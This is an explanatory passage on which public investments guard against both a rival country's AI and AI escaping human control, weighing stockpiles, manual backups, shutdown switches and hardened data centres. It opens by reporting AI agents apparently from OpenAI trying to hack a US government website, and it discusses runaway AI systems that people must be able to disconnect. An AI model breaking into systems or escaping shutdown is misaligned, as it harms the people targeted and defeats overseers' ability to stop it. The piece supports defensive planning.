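Ordinary security sometimes keeps AI agents out. Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website, according to the AI evaluator Transluce, and the department found no sign of any impact. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had not confirmed this attempt.

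### Which investments serve both purposes

The entries in this table are judgements.

| Investment | Against a rival's AI | Against AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of food, fuel and medicine | Give a government time to refuse a demand | Make an emergency shutdown bearable |
| Manual operation and offline backups | Shorten disruption | Keep services running without the suspect AI |
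| Respirators and clean air | Weaken biological threats | Weaken biological threats |
| Proved software | Rules out some flaws | Rules out some flaws, if people can trust the checker and specification |
| Fallback AI from another developer | Keeps working after a cut-off | Can check the first AI's work, unless both share a fault |
| Tariffs and military retaliation | May deter coercion | Little use |
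| Monitoring and shutdown switches at AI companies | Little use if the companies are abroad | Can stop a runaway AI at its source |
| Hardened data centres | Protect an AI project from sabotage | May make a runaway AI harder to stop |
| Keeping up with the leader in AI | Prevents a wide gap | Creates another system that could escape control |

Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the government's order. Such shutdown switches could help with an American model that escaped control, but they would not reduce what China could do with a lead in AI.

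The two purposes can also conflict within a single company. A power company that fears a rival's AI has good reason to let its own AI block intruders and reroute electricity without waiting for staff. If that AI became dangerous, the company would need people who could disconnect it and run the substations by hand. It can prepare for both, but it would have to keep paying and training operators it rarely needs.
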